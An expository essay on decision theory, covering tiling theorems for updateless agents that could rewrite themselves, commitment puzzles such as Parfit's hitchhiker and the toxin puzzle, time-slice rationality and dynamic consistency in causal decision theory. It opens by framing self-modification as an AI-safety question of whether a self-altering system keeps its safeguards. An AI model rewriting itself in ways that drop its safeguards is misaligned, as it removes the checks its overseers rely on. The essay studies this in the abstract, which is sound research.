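Demski and colleagues try to prove that some updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. In their terms, one time-slice of an agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify it. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier time-slices trust later ones, so that the agent isn't motivated to change those properties. Their interest comes from AI safety, where it matters whether a system that can alter itself would keep its safeguards. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for earlier work on agents that reason by logical proof, but the problem doesn't arise in the same way for agents that reason with probabilities. They present their results as mathematical sketches.

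The first theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects the results, much as in the problems Yudkowsky calls decision-determined. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewrite. For example, instead of rewriting herself on Monday so that she saves on Tuesday, Anna could pretend to rewrite herself and then save on Tuesday anyway. In a fair world the two policies are equally good, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers the one with the rewrite.

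The authors find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has already settled every later act, so there is no later choice for the agent to trust. Real agents can't plan for everything and have to work some things out as they go. A useful theorem should therefore cover an agent that trusts its later self without being able to predict what that self will do.

This is why they turn to UDT1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time. But like the numbered copies, a UDT1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability r to pressing red on the other occasion, pressing green is worth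 $10 × (1 − r) and pressing red is worth $5 × r. So it presses red if r is above two-thirds, and it may do so both times. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1.

The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in it also looks at least as good taken by itself. Under this assumption, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The paper notes that this more or less assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what the paper was meant to explain.

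The third theorem gives the agent's reasoning more of a role. Suppose Anna follows UDT1.0 and can rewrite herself on Monday so that she will save on Tuesday. The proof compares expected utilities, all judged from her prior:

EU(rewrite to save on Tuesday)

= EU(pretend to rewrite, and save on Tuesday)

≤ EU(best Monday act without a rewrite, and best Tuesday act)

≤ EU(best Monday act without a rewrite, and whatever her rule picks on Tuesday)

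= EU(best Monday act without a rewrite)

The first equality is a fairness assumption. The next line follows because the best pair of acts is at least as good as any other pair. The line after that assumes both that Anna expects her later choice to be worth at least as much as the best specific act she could name now, and that the act that looks best to her on Tuesday is also the best one to combine with Monday's act. The last line holds because she is certain that she will follow her rule on Tuesday, even if she doesn't know which act it will pick, so being told that she will follow it adds nothing.

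The theorem also requires that a rewrite changes the response to only one observation and doesn't force any further rewrites, which the paper acknowledges is a severe restriction. The paper also admits that Anna needs a great deal of faith in her later choice, and compares this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The theorems show only that such an agent never strictly prefers a rewrite, so it might still make one if it were indifferent. The expected utilities in them are calculated from the agent's own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior would trust itself just as much as one with a sensible prior.

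### Bets on mathematical facts

The theorems don't yet cover an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows. An earlier essay by Demski, *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), suggests how such an agent should reason about mathematical possibilities that turn out to be false. It proposes that the right method is the one an agent would rewrite itself to use if it didn't already use it.

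The argument uses a bettor called Sandy. Omega considers offering her bets on distant digits of π that neither of them can predict. Suppose she would win $120 or lose $100 with equal probability, so that each bet is worth $10 to her. Omega can't force her to pay, so it offers a bet only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. Sandy is updateless about coin tosses and would honour a bet on one. But suppose she keeps revising her probabilities for mathematical facts as she works more of them out. When she loses and sees a proof of the digit, she stops giving any weight to the possibility that she could have won. Paying then looks like a pure loss, so she refuses. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet.

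Sandy would therefore want to rewrite herself to keep giving weight to the digits she had ruled out. She can't freeze all her mathematical beliefs, because she needs to learn which statements are provable and which are contradictory. Demski suggests treating the results of her logical checks as observations. In her prior, each check would be a random process that might report a contradiction at any step. The chance could be 25% at the first step and halve at each later one, for a total of 50%. Her policy would then specify an action for each possible series of reports, including series that no correct check could produce.

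Demski raises two objections. The first is that Sandy's original decision procedure is only loosely specified, so it isn't certain that she would refuse to pay. The second is that Omega needs its own way of working out what Sandy would do if she lost, and may be forcing that way of reasoning on her. Demski thinks a more general argument answers both. Any change in how Sandy approximates her prior can lead her to act against her earlier plans, whoever she is dealing with, so she has a reason to keep the approximation fixed and treat later results as observations.

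This gives Sandy a good reason to keep weighing possibilities she has since ruled out, but it may not single out one correct way of doing so. The decision method an agent would rewrite itself to use depends on how it reasons before the rewrite. For example, if Omega had already examined a CDT agent's old code and decided whether to offer a bet, the agent would not adopt the new method for that bet.

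## Whether a later self has reason to keep an earlier commitment

An updateless agent that pays in counterfactual mugging follows its earlier policy even though it knows it will get nothing in return. A critic can accept that the earlier self had reason to want the later self to pay and still ask what reason the later self has to do so. Three cases illustrate the disagreement.

### Three cases

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 in town. In the desert, he has good reason to want to be someone who will pay. In town, she can't force him to pay and they will never meet again, so paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing.

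Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has much the same structure. The agent can see $1,000 in the small box, and can also see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor has filled the large box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, and that the agent takes the $1,000 if the large box is empty. Before the prediction, a policy of leaving the $1,000 if the million is there is worth

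0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and a policy of always taking both is worth $11,000, as in the ordinary version. An agent looking at the million faces a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

The third case comes from *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983). A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She needn't drink the toxin to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind. But if she plans at midnight to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract rules out hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

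The billionaire pays for an intention, whereas the driver and the predictor respond to what they expect the agent to do. Kavka thinks most people could not earn the money, or would find it extremely hard. He holds that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, and that people can't intend at will any more than they can believe at will. The million dollars gives a person a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she knows that tomorrow she will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.

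### Resolute choice

McClennen's answer to such cases is resolute choice. A sophisticated agent predicts that it won't drink the toxin tomorrow, so it can't form the intention tonight. A resolute agent decides tonight on both the intention and the drinking, and then carries out that decision tomorrow. The philosopher David Gauthier defended the related view that an act can be rational because it comes from a disposition that it was rational to have.

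Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, tries to derive resolute choice from causal decision theory (CDT). An ordinary causal model of the toxin puzzle contains the act and its effects. Drinking causes sickness and doesn't affect the bank balance, so not drinking is better whatever the scanner found. Spohn's "reflexive" model adds the agent's decision as a variable. The decision to drink causes both the drinking and the scanner's reading, and the reading causes the payment.

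In Spohn's version the prize is $10,000 and the sickness lasts three hours. Suppose the agent would pay $1,000 to avoid the sickness. Then:

Value of deciding to drink: $10,000 − $1,000 = $9,000

Value of deciding not to drink: $0

Effect of the drinking alone: −$1,000

The best decision differs from the best act, and Spohn holds that a rational agent maximises the value of the decision. The decision causes both the scan's result and the drinking at noon, twelve hours later, so nothing acts backwards in time. If one leaves the decision out of the model, the drinking seems to affect the earlier scan.

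One objection is that the agent will decide again at noon. Spohn replies that the model should represent the agent's own view of its situation. If the agent still regards tomorrow's choice as open at midnight, it hasn't decided, and the scanner will detect this. Deciding to drink includes deciding not to reopen the question, though the agent might reasonably reopen it if something happened that it had never imagined. An agent can also choose when to decide, and here it does better by deciding early.

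Spohn had defended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem for more than twenty years before he applied this model to it. If some earlier fact about the agent caused both its decision and the prediction, the decision can't affect the prediction, and the agent should take both boxes. But the agent may see itself as having decided before the prediction, in which case the decision helped cause the prediction and one-boxing is better. The smoking lesion can't be modelled this way, because no decision to abstain could have prevented the lesion. Spohn was also influenced by a version of Newcomb's problem repeated over a hundred rounds. If the predictor foresees that a rational agent will always take both boxes, the agent ends up with $100,000 instead of $100 million.

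Many people who face Newcomb's problem will never have thought about it before. Spohn answers that such a person can discover that she was already committed. On his account, the predictor has seen how rational she is in general and has inferred that she will do what rationality requires here. This is the weakest step in the account, because it assumes that rationality requires one-boxing, which two-boxers deny. Spohn claims only that an agent may see the case this way without believing anything causally mysterious. He doesn't claim that everyone must, because it is too unclear how the predictor works.

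Spohn discusses an opaque box, but the same reasoning would cover transparent ones. An agent that decided in advance to leave the $1,000 if it saw the million can't treat seeing the million as an unexpected reason to reconsider.

Sticking to a decision takes what Spohn calls commitment power, and the amount required varies. Nobody has enough to resist the Sirens, so Ulysses was right to use ropes. Drinking the toxin takes some courage. Spohn thinks one-boxing takes very little commitment power, since the agent has no disgust to overcome.

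### Loyalty to a past self

One can also defend the recommendations of logical decision theory without claiming that they belong to a theory of rational choice. Nearly everyone agrees that the traveller should bind himself to pay if he can do so while still in the desert. Because such situations may come up without warning, an agent has reason to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It will then act much as functional decision theory (FDT) recommends, but its reason for paying the driver will be something like loyalty to its past self. This defence doesn't require the claim that paying changes the past. Its defenders say that people already do such things on a small scale, as when someone resolves at night to get up early and does so despite not feeling like it.

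A case adapted from one by the philosopher William MacAskill shows how much loyalty might require. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb if and only if a predictor, now long dead, expected the agent to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, but the agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box. Beforehand, a policy of always taking the left-hand box would have replaced an almost certain clean-up with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. An agent could reasonably have committed itself to that policy, and loyalty would now require it to take the box with the bomb.

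It is easier to understand someone choosing to die to keep a promise than because of a calculation about a prediction, but that does not show that the agent has enough reason to make the choice. If loyalty is one consideration among others, it could justify paying a $1,000 fare, but the fear of burning to death would surely outweigh it. Defenders who claim that loyalty overrides everything else need to explain why.

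A causal theorist could also accept the whole account, since on it the later self's reason depends on whether that self cares about loyalty. Kavka allows that a promise to oneself might earn the million for someone who takes pride in never breaking such promises, but he considers such people strange.

### Time-slices as separate agents

The opposing view treats a person's earlier and later selves much like two different people. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends it for beliefs, with two principles:

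- Synchronicity: what attitudes an agent ought to have at a time doesn't depend directly on its attitudes at other times.
- Impartiality: an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times play the same role as its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

In one argument, Hedden imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but Hedden argues that we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her present evidence, without settling that question. He also argues that being rational means believing and behaving sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. On this view, the past matters only through its effects on that state, such as memories.

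Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, argues that an agent's options at any time are the decisions it can make at that time. On this view, a series of acts over several days is not an option, so the series can't be irrational if each decision in it was rational. In an example from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman with left-wing views expects to be a conservative at sixty. He can give $50,000 to left-wing causes now, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each gift looks best to the self who makes it, although both selves would prefer no gifts to two that cancel out. Hedden treats this as a prisoner's dilemma between the two selves, in which neither need be irrational. If the young man could bind his older self, he should do so.

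Unlike the nobleman, whose values change, the traveller in town wants the same things he wanted in the desert and has only learned more. DiGiovanni extends the time-slice view to this kind of case, using the transparent boxes. DiGiovanni starts from the claim that two selves with different evidence are different decision-makers, and that the earlier one's point of view has no special authority over the later one. A resolute chooser can accept that the two selves have different evidence but reply that the plan already allowed for this, since it specified what to do on seeing the million.

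Some critics of Hedden also think that rationality makes demands over time. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some norms apply to processes, which take time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm to fill in the details of partial plans, as when someone who has decided to take a degree still has to choose a subject. Hedden has replied that requirements on processes may derive from requirements on single moments. Even if the critics are right, a requirement to fill in a plan's details isn't a requirement to stick to a plan that has become costly, and the plan to leave the $1,000 has no details to fill in.

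DiGiovanni's next premise is that an intention is not a commitment. If the earlier self can bind the later one, even by purely psychological means, ordinary reasoning from the earlier standpoint shows that it should. Merely intending to one-box leaves the later self free to decide and creates no obligation, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige anyone else to follow it. Spohn would answer that a genuine decision does bind, without any outside force, because the agent sees that it is rational to be committed. In a dialogue at the end of his paper, a sceptic suggests asking a friend to return the $10,000 if the agent doesn't drink. Spohn's spokesman is baffled by this and says he doesn't need to guard against his own rationality.

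DiGiovanni asks why the earlier self should have this confidence. It would be circular to answer that the later self will recognise one-boxing as rational. Either belief about whether rational people keep such resolutions could be self-confirming, like Armstrong's linkings. A traveller who believes that they do will keep his, so the driver rescues him, while one who believes the opposite would break his, so she leaves him behind. The first belief is much more useful in the desert, but this doesn't show that it is true.

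The central premise is that the later self knows what the boxes hold. It shares the earlier self's values and is glad to have the million, but it can't make the million more likely to be there. DiGiovanni argues that choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help, because one-boxing is the best policy only according to probabilities that the later self no longer has. Spohn's spokesman replies to this sort of objection by granting that someone who decides afresh at noon maximises expected utility by not drinking the toxin. He says that he too maximises it, by drinking the toxin, because he decided at midnight. Both use the same rule but disagree about when the decision takes place. This reply works only if the midnight decision settled the matter, so it depends on the earlier dispute about whether intentions bind.

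DiGiovanni also offers an analogy for Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. If she refused, it would be odd to ask why. A resolute chooser will reply that the traveller had resolved to pay and the mother had made no such resolution. The analogy is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks the resolution is irrelevant.

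People often do carry out earlier intentions when they would rather not. DiGiovanni replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since they formed the intention, or the intention was itself the decision, leaving nothing to decide. In other cases the later self has its own reasons. Someone who worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to carry on than to go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view. Spohn's spokesman doubts that such explanations cover every case of people acting on old decisions. How firmly people can bind themselves by resolving to do something is partly a question for psychology, and people probably differ.

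If intentions bind less than people think, people may also overrate their acausal influence. Suppose someone resolves to one-box but could easily have changed her mind, and the predictor took this into account. If she then one-boxes out of loyalty to the resolution, she gives up $1,000 for a commitment that never had its full benefit. Even a weak resolution could be worth making, because keeping it costs at most $1,000, and that is outweighed if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points. But this is a reason for the earlier self to make the resolution. Once the later self can see the million, leaving the $1,000 behind costs her $1,000, regardless of how much the resolution helped to put the million there.

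DiGiovanni accepts that convincing oneself of updatelessness in advance can be useful, but worries that people will apply it where this justification is missing because no earlier self existed to make the commitment. For example, nobody existed before knowing whether they would exist, so nobody could have made a commitment from that standpoint.

### Is inconsistency a fault?

A resolute chooser might argue that a theory must be flawed if its followers foreseeably abandon their own plans. Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance is a good test of this argument because the agent learns nothing about the outside world between its two choices. Schwarz examines the case in detail in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

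In the first stage, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent is almost certain that she predicted correctly. In the second stage, before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are:

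| Plan | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent first considers the second stage, where it will bet that the predictor was right because it trusts her. Given that bet, if she predicted one-boxing, the agent gets $125 by one-boxing and $25 by two-boxing. If she predicted two-boxing, it gets $25 by two-boxing and loses $75 by one-boxing. The agent can therefore settle on either choice, as long as it expects her to have predicted it.

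A CDT agent comparing whole plans would reject both sequences that end in a bet that the predictor was right. Whatever she predicted, one-boxing and betting that she was right pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting that she was wrong. Two-boxing and betting that she was right always pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting that she was wrong. So the agent should plan to bet that she was wrong, but at the second stage it bets that she was right.

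Ahmed uses this case to challenge the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that an identifiable alternative would have paid more. He holds that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences, where CDT violates it. Schwarz replies that the point of the principle is to make the best of one's present situation, and that at each stage the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another agent. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma know that both would have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies similarly by distinguishing direct control over a single choice from indirect control over a sequence. Schwarz concludes that some forms of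 CDT allow plans and later choices to diverge, but that this isn't obviously a flaw.

Schwarz's follow-up, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives an example in which the power to commit would make the agent worse off. The agent can also toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. If the agent has to choose a whole plan, no plan with a definite number of boxes is stable, because once the agent settles on one, it expects the predictor to have foreseen this and prefers another. The only plan it can stick to is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong. This pays $125 on average if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. Each is equally likely, so the plan is worth $75.

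In Newcomb Insurance, an agent that makes the two choices separately can one-box, bet that the predictor was right, and expect $125. This assumes the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, in which an agent with several stable choices takes the best. Such an agent should therefore not bind its later self here, even if it can, because a predictor who foresees a coin toss is less likely to have filled the box. Schwarz shows that, leaving aside some bizarre cases, an agent following this version of CDT carries out a plan it could rationally choose, unless having control over the whole sequence is evidence that its options are worse. An evidential agent avoids the conflict in Newcomb Insurance, since one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right is both its best plan and its best pair of separate choices, but it expects the same $125.

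In other cases, departing from a plan is expensive. A commenter on the follow-up described three boxes, A, B and C. The agent picks one, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next, with A coming after C. A perfect predictor has left the agent's final box empty, put $100 in the box after it, and put a bill for $100 in the box before it. Suppose the agent has picked A, and thinks it will keep A with probability x. For a CDT agent, the options are worth:

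Keep A: x × $0 + (1 − x) × (−$100) = $100x − $100

Exchange A for B: x × $100 + (1 − x) × $0 − $60 = $100x − $60

Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so the agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. At the start it would have planned not to pay, since it could have picked B for free, and it would have broken even by keeping to that plan. Schwarz granted that the agent must pay if the predictor can foresee how its indecision will end, and called the case worrying.

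Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also construct a sequence of choices in which an agent who follows causal decision theory is certain to lose money. Evidential decision theory has a comparable problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which evidential theorists predictably do worse than causal theorists, and remarks that for almost any pair of theories, one can construct cases that favour either one.
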